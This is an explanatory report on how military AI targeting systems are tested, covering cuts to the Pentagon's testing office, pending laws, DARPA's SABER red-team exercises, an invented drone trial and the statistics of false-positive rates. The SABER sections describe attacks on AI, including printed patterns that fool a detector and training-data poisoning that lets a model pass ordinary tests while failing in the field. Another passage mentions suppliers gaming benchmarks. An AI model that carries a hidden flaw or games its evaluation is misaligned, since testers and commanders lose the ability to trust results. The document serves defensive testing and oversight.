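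DOT&E's oversight list also shrank by about a third, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years of slow growth. The staff cuts do not explain all of this, since GAO found that several factors lay behind the decisions to remove programmes. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose, from about three before the cuts to nearly four by January 2026.

The directive requires testing whether or not a programme is on the list, but removal changes who checks that testing. DOT&E approves test plans only for major programmes and those it oversees, and the manual lets it approve departures from the manual's procedures only for systems on the list. For other programmes, the service that wants the weapon also decides whether its own agency has tested it well enough.

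The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They warned of a growing risk that weapons would reach the troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Targeting software's weaknesses need to be documented so that a commander knows, for example, that a detector confuses buses with troop carriers and can keep it away from towns.

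These are the views of staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not identify a weapon whose flaws testers had missed, which would be hard to do within a year of the cuts. GAO also credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. But some damage had already occurred. A stop-work order on a support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, ran the data store. The office also lost some of the secure rooms its staff need for classified programmes.

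GAO's interviewees also feared that the services could use the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and for weapons wanted within a few years, to avoid some operational testing. Many new drones are the kind of product this route was made for. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes and classified ones.

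DOT&E may face more cuts, since the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would reduce its funds by two thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The public also sees less of the office's work. DOT&E began keeping some findings in a restricted edition of its annual report in early 2022, and in 2026 the Pentagon removed test reports from public view. Congress can still demand the reports, but journalists, researchers and allied governments without special access have lost what was often the only official account of whether a weapon worked.

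### A new directive and a new law

The national-security AI memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 set a deadline of about 3 September for a revised Directive 3000.09. No report of a new version had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the text without announcing it, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned government contractors in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The memorandum provides few clues about testing. It calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for "rigorous" testing, and it requires an annual review of the directive.

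Congress is also writing rules into the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. Liang describes a Senate committee version, approved in June, that would put the senior review and criteria for testing into law. It would make DOT&E responsible for "ensuring" that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, restoring the stronger verb from 2012. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would let investigators count the false positives that an operator caught in time, which otherwise go unrecorded. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the Pentagon would have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

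The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left the details to the department.

None of these clauses was law as of 9 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and the House each released a negotiated text on 8 December, but differences between the two remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The research and testing part of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no general section on autonomous weapons. The Senate's clauses may still appear elsewhere in the bill, since Congress often puts AI rules in other parts.

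The same part of the House text does respond to the problems at DOT&E. One section deals with the office's deputy directors, whose senior posts were abolished in the 2025 reorganisation, and with the availability of its annual reports. Another deals with a repository for test data, which could reduce the contractor dependence that GAO described. A third revises an alternative test pathway for selected programmes.

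One proposal in the Senate bill would have the opposite effect. The committee proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, which would develop doctrine and prepare forces to use them. According to a summary of the bill by PolicyRisk, the head of that command would also be the main operational test authority for such systems. The same person would then be responsible for spreading autonomous weapons through the armed forces and for finding out whether they work. That arrangement would do worse on the first of the five questions than the service test agencies do.

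Hegseth has since announced his own command with a similar purpose. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it is due to begin work by October 2027 and that its planners want "service-like" powers. The planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the Secretary can delegate his existing authority. The memo does not mention testing, but each service has its own test agency, so a command with service-like powers could ask for one too.

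### Speed, and whether testers should be able to stop a weapon

The Pentagon justifies speed by arguing that delay also kills people, since a base without drone defences is exposed while it waits for careful testing. When Hegseth issued new counter-drone orders in October, a spokesperson for the responsible task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Another memo targeted the long approval process for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The White House adds that rivals are already using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that better AI can spare civilians by making strikes more precise.

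Slow testing can also be worse for safety than quick testing. In a war where both sides change their drones and jammers every few weeks, a year-long test would examine software that is no longer in use.

Critics answer that speed multiplies undetected errors, because one faulty classifier can go into thousands of drones and every copy will make the same mistake. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to use the defence bill to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations in military AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the bill's provisions, told NOTUS that the law was not keeping up with the technology. The claim that AI spares civilians also depends on testing, because nobody can know that a system is more precise than the people it replaces without measuring both.

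Faster testing, with more staff, automated tests and data prepared in advance, could settle much of this disagreement. It is harder to agree on what should happen when a weapon does badly in a quick test. In describing the Senate bill, Liang mentions no power for DOT&E to stop a weapon that fails. Congress could give the office that power by requiring its written certification before any autonomous weapon enters service.

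Patriot is a good argument for giving testers a veto, since the people who knew about the fault could not compel anyone to fix it. A programme manager who expects a real refusal also has a reason to give testers data and access from the start. The main objection is that testers answer for the false positives they let through but not for the soldiers who die waiting for a weapon, so they would tend to refuse too often. Elected leaders and commanders are responsible for both kinds of loss, and a veto would take the decision away from them. It would also do nothing about faults that arise after fielding, as at Minab, where the wrong label was in a database that had been in use for decades.

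Powers weaker than a veto might provide much of the benefit. DOT&E could be allowed to delay a weapon for a fixed period, such as 60 days, while the programme office responds to its findings. Another option is to let the Secretary overrule the testers only by sending Congress a signed statement that gives the measured error rate and the reasons for accepting it. Testers could also certify a weapon for some conditions and not others, such as open sea but not a port full of fishing boats. All of these options require DOT&E to have enough staff to produce findings quickly. With 45 posts, a veto could create a backlog of weapons awaiting review.

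### Britain, NATO and the legal reviews

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, including software that is not part of a weapon, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09. Teams must plan testing, verification and validation over a system's whole life, and senior officers must take responsibility for the risks, but these officers work for the ministry that buys the system. Britain has no counterpart to DOT&E with a legal duty to report test findings to Parliament, and the ministry does not routinely publish error rates for targeting software.

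NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI include reliability and traceability, and its Data and AI Review Board set out to develop a certification standard. But member states own most of the weapons and test them under national rules, so NATO cannot keep a member's drone out of service. The alliance does buy some systems for its own headquarters, including a version of Maven that it acquired in 2025. It has published no false-positive rate for that system.

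Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, this legal review depends on the quality of the technical tests. A lawyer cannot judge whether the weapon can tell soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them, in which surroundings, and who measured the error rate.

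States also conduct Article 36 reviews of their own weapons. The article does not require an outside reviewer or a published result, and only a minority of the more than 170 parties have publicly described a standing procedure. National rules determine whether the lawyers can stop a weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. As with the senior review, it can be unclear when an upgraded weapon has changed enough to count as new.

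A treaty could set common standards. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. Governments have discussed this for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They asked a group of experts to prepare elements of an agreement before the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. The guiding principles that the parties adopted in 2019 call for risk assessments during the design, testing and deployment of weapons, but leave these to each state and provide no international inspector or shared test dataset. The convention also works by consensus, so any one government can block a stricter rule.

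### China, Russia and Israel

For China, Russia and Israel, most of the five questions have no public answer. None of the three publishes test reports on its targeting software, and none has released a rulebook as detailed as the American manual. An armed force can test thoroughly and publish nothing, so the lack of published material is not evidence of poor testing. But it means claims about the accuracy of their systems, favourable or not, usually rest on the maker's word, leaks or captured equipment.

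China and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I. China has issued position papers calling for human control over military AI, but it has not disclosed who tests targeting systems for the People's Liberation Army, whether those testers use data the developer has never seen, or whether they have ever kept a weapon out of service. Russia has told other governments that its forces follow an official policy on AI in weapons, but it has published no test data. Much of what outsiders know about Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has taken apart wrecked examples. Wreckage can reveal the processor and sometimes the software, but not how many wrong targets the drone chose.

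Outsiders know slightly more about Israel's testing because of the officers who spoke about Lavender. In their disputed account, the army did its own spot check, with no sign of an outside tester, test cases the developers had never seen, or anyone outside the chain of command who could have refused approval. Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and the army has not published its own account of how it tests such software.

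## How is a red-team exercise on a military AI system run?

Directive 3000.09 requires American weapons to work against adaptive adversaries, so a red team has to play the adversary in tests. The Pentagon has long had written procedures for red-teaming computer networks, but it had none for AI in drones and vehicles in March 2025, when DARPA announced a programme to develop such procedures. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes the planned exercises in unusual detail.

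### Why DARPA started SABER

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls the input to an AI model can make it give wrong answers. But *SABER*, DARPA's programme summary, says that nobody had demonstrated such attacks "in operational settings" and concludes that the risks to AI systems in battle remained largely unknown.

Laboratory attackers have two advantages that an enemy usually lacks. They often have the model's weights, which they can use to calculate the most damaging change to an image, and they control exactly what the model receives. In the field, a printed pattern meant to fool a drone has to work in glare and rain, from odd angles, and through a moving camera. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper limit on how well the attacks would work in the field, and wants to know how close to that limit a real enemy could get.

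That limit applies to the attacks researchers have tried, mostly one at a time. An enemy could combine them, for example by breaking into a sensor to learn about the model and then designing camouflage to fool it. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored such combinations. Laboratory results may therefore understate the danger of combined attacks, though they may also overstate the danger of any single one.

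### Who takes part, and what they attack

SABER brings together three groups. Contractors develop ways to attack AI, and one contractor combines these into a common toolkit. The "blue teams", which develop existing military systems, lend those systems for testing. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and federally funded research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' help and assesses the damage.

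The red team can use physical objects, misleading inputs designed for a particular model, hacking, and electronic warfare, which means interfering with sensors or radio signals. Every attack must work through the AI. For example, the team may alter the camera images that a vehicle's AI steers by, but may not hack the steering directly. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the retraining data.

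Attacks on training data are a particular problem for testers. DARPA gives the example of an intruder who alters the data so that a model performs badly in one kind of environment but still does well on test ranges, and would therefore pass a conventional test. DARPA told bidders that it would test data pipelines containing altered data, but did not guarantee that the blue teams would retrain their models on that data.

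| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving off-road vehicle | Drones with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, laser ranging, radar, GPS | Cameras, possibly thermal imaging |
| Task | Drive across rough ground to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Lower the share of missions that succeed |
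| Planned location | US West Coast | US East Coast |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline for its performance. It then has two or three months between experiments to study the results and prepare better attacks. This resembles an adaptive adversary more closely than a single test would. The blue teams will receive feedback, but improving their defences is outside SABER's scope, and DARPA does not pay them under the programme to do so.

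#### How much the red team knows

The call for proposals ruled out giving the red team passwords, model weights or planted backdoors in advance. DARPA later told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would experiment with four levels of access. As the terms are usually used, a white-box attacker can see the whole model, including its weights, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. DARPA does not define the fourth level, "hidden-box", but the attacker presumably cannot even do that.

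Comparing results across access levels shows how much protection secrecy provides. Guarding the weights is a useful defence if an attack works only with white-box access, but the owners need a better detector if the attack works just as well with hidden-box access.

#### How DARPA measures success

The main score is called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, so P is 0.5 if an attack halves a vehicle's speed. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. According to Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the weights a, b and c add up to one and can differ between the two exercises. DARPA wants the score to rise to 10%, 20% and then 40% above the baseline over the last three experiments.

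Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack has a P of 0.5, a T of 0.4 and a C of 0.3. The weighted average is 0.4, so the score is 2.5. If the red team then halves the time and cost, the score rises 41% to about 3.5, enough to meet the final target, but the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Rewarding cheap attacks makes sense because an enemy can repeat them, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the damage has grown.

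Neither exercise counts false positives in its main measure. A drone fails a strike mission whether it finds no target or attacks a bus, so the government team would have to record the second result separately to learn how often an attack on the system causes it. DARPA does plan to consider the effect on a human supervisor's decisions, which matters if the supervisor is expected to catch false positives.

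The government team also has a conflict of interest, because it assesses the exercises but belongs to the red team, and DARPA applies the ARTE score to that whole team. Its members therefore have a reason to make an attack look effective. The maker of a weapon has the opposite bias, so a third group with no stake in either result would be a better judge.

#### Where the programme stands

DARPA planned to begin in November 2025, but the known contracts came later. In February 2026 it awarded the arms maker BAE Systems $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). A notice in BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin that month. In May Kitware (2026), an American software company,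 announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

If the 24-month schedule started in February, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. No results had appeared by early December 2026. They may never appear in full, because participants need a Secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. The agency hopes to pass the methods on to DOT&E, among others.

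### An exercise step by step

The plans for SABER leave out some details that matter for counting false positives, such as how to score them. In an invented example, an army is considering a small drone whose software marks tanks for an operator, who decides whether to attack. The test range holds 10 real tanks, 12 civilian trucks and 8 inflatable decoy tanks. Marking a truck or a decoy is a false positive.

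The organisers first decide what mission they are testing and what harm they want to prevent. Here the drone flies along a road, and the harm is marking a civilian truck as a tank. Marking a decoy matters less because it would probably waste only a missile. Before anyone flies, they also set an error limit for the test. Even under attack, the drone should mark a truck as a tank no more than 5% of the times it passes one. If the organisers chose the limit after seeing the results, they could set it to match whatever the drone achieved.

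Next they write a threat model, which describes what the enemy knows, what he has access to, and how much time and money he has. In this example, the enemy has recovered a crashed drone, so he can run its detector on his own computer, but he does not have the training data or the maker's help. He controls the road, so he can put covers on passing trucks, but he cannot reach the drone's radio link or the maker's network. He has two weeks and $200 per truck. He wants to draw missiles away from his tanks, and perhaps to publicise an attack on civilians.

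The result depends heavily on what the organisers assume about the enemy. A poor detector passes if the imagined enemy is too weak. If the enemy has unlimited time and full access, almost every detector will fail, and the army learns little about which to buy. The organisers should therefore base the threat model on intelligence about a real opponent and record where they had to guess.

The safety rules are set before the first flight. The drone carries no explosives, nobody sits in the trucks, and a safety pilot can take control at any time. Jamming stays within approved frequencies because it can disrupt aircraft and phones outside the range. If the red team attacks computers, it works on an isolated copy of the network. Any model it deliberately damages stays in that copy and is never loaded onto a drone that troops will use.

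The team then measures a baseline by flying the drone without an attack. These flights confirm that the drone works, the instruments record properly and the detector performs roughly as the maker promised. Otherwise, a faulty camera could be mistaken for a successful attack. In the example's baseline flights, the drone marks nine in ten tanks and very few trucks, whether the trucks are bare or under plain covers.

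The baseline is a poor comparison for the attack because the weather and light may have changed by the following week. The organisers therefore schedule another 40 flights in random order, 20 with the attack and 20 without. On flights without the attack, all 12 trucks have plain covers. On attack flights, six trucks chosen at random each time have covers printed with the red team's pattern, and the other six have plain ones. Every truck is covered so that the organisers can tell whether the pattern or the cover itself caused any errors.

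Each object carries a GPS recorder, which provides the ground truth, an independent record of where the object was. Scorers who belong to neither the red team nor the maker match the drone's marks to those positions. They do not know which flights included the attack, because someone who expects the attack to work may resolve doubtful cases in its favour. They see only coordinates, since a picture would reveal the covers.

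The drone passes every object once per flight, so each set of 20 flights includes 200 passes over tanks. The table shows how often it marked each kind of object. The last column comes from a retest after the maker changed the detector.

| Object | Without attack | With attack | With the same attack, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 180 of 200 (90%) | 178 of 200 (89%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
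| Trucks with plain covers | 6 of 240 (2.5%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 2 of 120 (2%) |
| Trucks with patterned covers | None present | 54 of 120 (45%) | 4 of 120 (3%) |
| Decoys | 64 of 160 (40%) | 66 of 160 (41%) | 50 of 160 (31%) |
| All non-targets | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 123 of 400 (31%) | 56 of 400 (14%) |

The pattern clearly works. The drone marked trucks with patterned covers 45% of the time, far above the 5% limit, and its results for the other trucks barely changed. The small differences for tanks and decoys could easily be due to chance. The percentages are also less certain than they appear from the counts, because 20 passes over one truck provide less information than one pass over each of 20 trucks.

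The combined false-positive rate, which rises from 17.5% to 31%, obscures much of this. Without the attack, 64 of the 70 false positives were decoys and six were marked trucks, but the attack raised the number of marked trucks to 57. An army that cares about civilians needs a separate rate for each kind of object.

The red team's report should list every attack, including those that failed, with the time and money each required. If only one of 30 patterns succeeded, for example, the report should say so. It should also name an official who must respond to the findings, so that flaws are not left unfixed as Patriot's were.

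In the example, the maker adds images of covered trucks to the training data and retrains the detector. In the retest, the false-positive rate for patterned covers is 3%, within the limit. But the drone now misses 36 tanks in 200 passes, compared with 22 under attack before the fix. The maker may have taught the detector to ignore the pattern, or may simply have raised the threshold. To find out, testers could adjust the old and new versions until both find the same share of tanks, then compare their false positives.

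A detector that resists one printed pattern may still be fooled by the next. The red team should have another two weeks to attack the new version, under the same threat model, before the army treats the problem as solved.

### Laboratory, simulation or live range

The army could run much of this example without flying a drone. The figures for daily trials below are rough and depend on the equipment, but they differ greatly between methods.

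| | Laboratory | Simulation | Live range |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the red team attacks | Stored images, or a camera in a controlled room | A virtual drone in computer-generated scenes | The real drone outdoors |
| Trials in a day | Many thousands of images | Hundreds or thousands of flights | Perhaps a few dozen flights |
| Main cost | Computers and specialists | Building the simulator and checking it against reality | Land, aircraft, crews and safety staff |
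| Main gap in realism | The attacker has more control than an enemy would | Light, materials and sensor faults may be wrong | Few places, seasons and types of object |

SABER's three known contracts total about $12.6 million for a programme with eight week-long experiments, or nearly $1.6 million per experiment. This is a rough guide to the cost of field work, because the contracts also pay for research between the experiments but exclude the government team and the systems under test.

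Testing hundreds of possible attacks in live trials is too expensive. It makes more sense to try them all on stored images, run the best through a simulator under different weather and viewing angles, and test a handful on the range. This can discard attacks that work only outdoors, such as one that depends on a reflection the simulator doesn't reproduce. The red team should also test on the range a few attacks that failed on images or in the simulator, to check whether those stages are rejecting the right ones.

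A test range also has limitations. The staff know where everything is, the roads are quiet, and the same few trucks appear in every flight. A simulator can fill a virtual town with thousands of vehicles, which matters for a system that will encounter far more civilian trucks than tanks.

### Other Pentagon red-teaming projects

SABER follows an earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which the agency announced in 2019 to make models harder to fool. GARD-funded researchers also built shared tools, including Armory, a software testbed that runs the same attacks against different defences so that others can repeat the comparison. Much of the work used stored data, though GARD also produced photographs of printed attack patterns in real surroundings. SABER carries out its attacks outdoors and leaves defence to the systems' owners.

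Other military red-teaming has dealt with language models. In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a crowdsourced pilot with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and answering questions as a medical chatbot. The office announced in January 2025 that the testers had reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

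A crowd of clinicians is good at finding medical errors that an engineer might not recognise. But the 800 findings don't show how often a model fails unless the office also reports how many questions the participants asked. The approach is also hard to transfer to weapons. When a bidder asked DARPA about using a crowdsourced team for SABER, the agency replied that the work would happen on site, which makes dispersed teams difficult.

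The Pentagon has since sought to automate part of the job. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", a common system for testing AI from any supplier. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The system would run automated red-team attacks, including prompts designed to mislead a model, and simulate poor network connections. Its benchmarks would have to resist "gaming", such as a supplier tuning a model to the test. Proposals were due on 24 March, but no award had become public by early December.

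Automation would let testers repeat the same attacks every time a supplier updates a model, which is not possible on a test range. It works especially well for language models because software can write and send thousands of prompts. That could help with models such as Claude inside Maven, which fall outside the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual. Automation would help less with a drone's tank detector, because somebody still has to print a cover, put it on a truck and fly the drone past it. Software could still help choose the attacks, and Bastian's long-term aim for SABER is a tool that recommends them to the red team based on information about the system.

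The request also requires evaluators to test whether people and AI working together do better than either alone, according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). In targeting, such a comparison could show whether staff who receive a misleading recommendation correct it or approve a strike they would have rejected without the software.

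## How low a false-positive rate can a test prove?

The organisers of the invented drone exercise allowed the drone to mark at most 5% of trucks as tanks. Software that scans ordinary traffic needs a much lower rate, because nearly all the vehicles are civilian. Suppose it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are enemy targets, with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. It marks about 47 of the targets, but also about 100 of the 9,950 other vehicles. Its precision is therefore about 32%, so about two out of three marks are wrong.

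A balanced test set would hide this problem. With 50 targets and 50 civilian vehicles, the same detector would mark about 47 targets and, on average, 0.5 civilian vehicles, for a precision of 99%. Recall and the false-positive rate change less than precision when the mix of vehicles changes, provided the individual vehicles are about as hard to recognise. Testers can therefore measure those two rates and calculate the precision for the mix they expect in the field, though an enemy may change that mix.

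Training data with too many targets can also cause false positives. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes "giraffing", in which a model detects giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many giraffes. A detector trained mostly on pictures of tanks could similarly classify tractors as tanks.

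For nine out of ten marks to be correct in the example, the detector could mark only about five of the 9,950 civilian vehicles. That is a false-positive rate of about one in 1,900. To prove that rate, testers would need to run the detector on about 5,600 non-targets without a single false positive.

### What an error-free test proves

A detector can make no errors in a test and still have a false-positive rate above zero. For example, one that wrongly marks an average of one non-target in 100 has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 non-targets.

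If the false-positive rate is p, the detector has a chance of 1 − p of handling one non-target correctly. Its chance of handling n independent non-targets correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which an error-free result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a test of n non-targets produces no false positives, it sets a 95% upper limit on the system's false-positive rate. If the true rate were above this limit, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one false positive. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An error-free test of 300 non-targets therefore gives a limit of about 1%.

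The same formula gives the number of trials testers need for a particular limit. If they allow one error, they must add the probability that a bad detector makes exactly one error, so the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Rate to prove, with 95% confidence | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
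| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 |

One error raises the required number of trials by nearly 60%. Testers must also choose how many trials to run and how many errors they will accept before they start. If they plan for 2,995 trials, see one error and then carry on to 4,742, they give the detector two chances to pass. A detector with a true rate of exactly one in 1,000 would then pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians have designed tests that allow for such interim decisions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends sequential testing, in which each round builds on the results of the last.

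Small tests also often fail good detectors. A detector that errs on one in 2,000 non-targets has half the error rate allowed by a limit of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. A test of 6,294 trials that allows two errors would raise its chance of passing to 39%. The maker of a good detector therefore has a reason to want a larger test, even though it costs more.

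The Patriot shootdowns show how quickly these numbers become impractical. In Iraq, the batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. To prove beforehand that the rate would be lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without an error, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

### Why 3,000 video frames are not 3,000 trials

The formula works only if the trials are independent. Consecutive video frames show the same truck from nearly the same angle in the same light. A detector that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right too, so the second frame adds little information.

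Imagine that a drone makes 30 flights past civilian vehicles and that testers take 100 frames from each. The detector makes no mistakes in the 3,000 frames, which would suggest an upper limit of 0.1%. Survey statisticians correct for related observations by dividing their number by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of frames per flight, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same flight, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 100 frames per flight and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. The 3,000 frames are then equivalent to about 59 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 5%, or 50 times the limit for 3,000 independent trials.

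Longer videos would barely help. At this correlation, 30 flights can never be equivalent to more than 60 independent trials, however many frames the testers take from each. If they instead took 10 frames from each of 300 flights, the same total of 3,000 frames would be equivalent to about 545 independent trials, and the upper limit would fall to about 0.55%.

The correlation is hard to measure in an error-free test, because there are no errors to compare. Testers can estimate it from an earlier test that did contain errors, or from how similar the detector's scores are within a flight. Counting each flight as one trial is the cautious choice. Thirty error-free flights then show, with 95% confidence, that the detector makes a false positive on fewer than about 9.5% of flights.

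Even separate flights have too much in common to count as independent tests if they pass the same few vehicles, as in the invented drone exercise. A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from new vehicles, places and days than from more pictures of the old ones.

### Four datasets, and how the last one wears out

A large test set is of little use if the developer has already built the model around it. DOT&E's testing manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), separates four kinds of data for this reason.

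| Dataset | Who has it | Use | What a low error rate on it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | Teaching the model | The model has fitted its examples |
| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | Adjusting the settings that control learning | The developers chose good settings for this data |
| Test | Developers and testers | Checking the finished model | The model works on new examples, often of a familiar kind |
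| Independent test | Testers only | Evaluating operational performance | The model works on examples its developers could not prepare for |

The programme manager must give testers the training data, but a trusted agent helps the testers keep the independent test set from the developers. Testers can then measure how much the two datasets differ. If they are very similar, a good result shows little about how the system performs in other conditions.

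With video, testers could follow the manual's ban on shared items and still defeat its purpose. If frame 100 of a flight is in the training set and frame 101 is in the independent set, no frame appears in both, but the model has in effect already trained on the test image. Testers can avoid this by assigning each flight, or preferably each location, entirely to one set.

According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI, developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing and may pass part of that to outside testers. This creates the same risk, because the test data is new to the model but comes from the same collection. If every picture in the collection is from one desert, every picture in the independent test set will be too.

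An independent test set also becomes less independent each time testers use it. Suppose a maker submits a detector, learns that it failed, retrains it and tries again. The maker never sees the test pictures, but each result helps it choose versions that happen to do well on them. If 20 versions all had a true false-positive rate of one in 1,000, each would have a 5% chance of passing the test of 2,995 non-targets. If their results were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%, although none was better than the others.

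Testers can slow this wear by limiting the number of attempts and reporting only whether the detector passed. But a maker needs to know about errors to fix them, so testers may have to reveal some pictures and replace them. The manual suggests that the independent set should grow over time and requires a plan for maintaining it. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) warns that each update to a fielded model could change its performance significantly, so maintaining the set takes money for as long as the system is in service.

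### When the answer key is wrong

Testers compare the detector's marks with labels that they treat as correct. Errors in those labels limit how low a rate the test can establish. If 15 of 3,000 vehicles labelled as civilian are really tanks, a perfect detector would mark all 15, and the testers would record a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They could not use this set to prove a rate below 0.1%, no matter how good the detector was.

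Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If the people who labelled the training data mistook a type of armoured ambulance for a troop carrier, the detector will learn their mistake. If the same people label the test data, each of these ambulances that the detector marks as a troop carrier will count as a true positive.

Experts can correct the labels that wrongly count against the detector by re-examining every picture on which the detector and the label disagree. They should also check a random sample of the pictures on which the two agree, without knowing what the detector decided, because the ambulance errors are among these. It is better to record what is in the scene when making the pictures, as in the drone exercise, but testers can do this only where they control the scene.

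### Rates for each kind of object, and per hour

The combined rate in the drone exercise obscured the effect of the attack, but a combined rate can hide a weakness even without an attack. In the following invented test, the detector mistakes one bus in five for a target but never a car or truck.

| Object | Number in test | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,700 | 0 | 0% |
| Trucks | 270 | 0 | 0% |
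| Buses | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All together | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |

The pooled rate of 0.2% gives cars 90 times the weight of buses. Testers could instead average the three rates, which gives 6.7%, but a commander could not tell from either figure that the system has a problem with buses. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook explains both methods for precision and recall, calling them micro-average and macro-average.

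Proving a separate rate for each type of object takes a much larger test. Even if the detector had made no mistakes on the 30 buses, the upper limit for buses would have been about 9.5%. Proving a rate below one in 1,000 for each of ten types, with 95% confidence for each type, takes 29,950 error-free trials. If the testers want to be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once, a simple correction raises the total to about 53,000. They will usually have to decide which mistakes would do the most harm and spend most of the trials on those. For a weapon used against vehicles near towns, buses and ambulances would take priority over parked cars.

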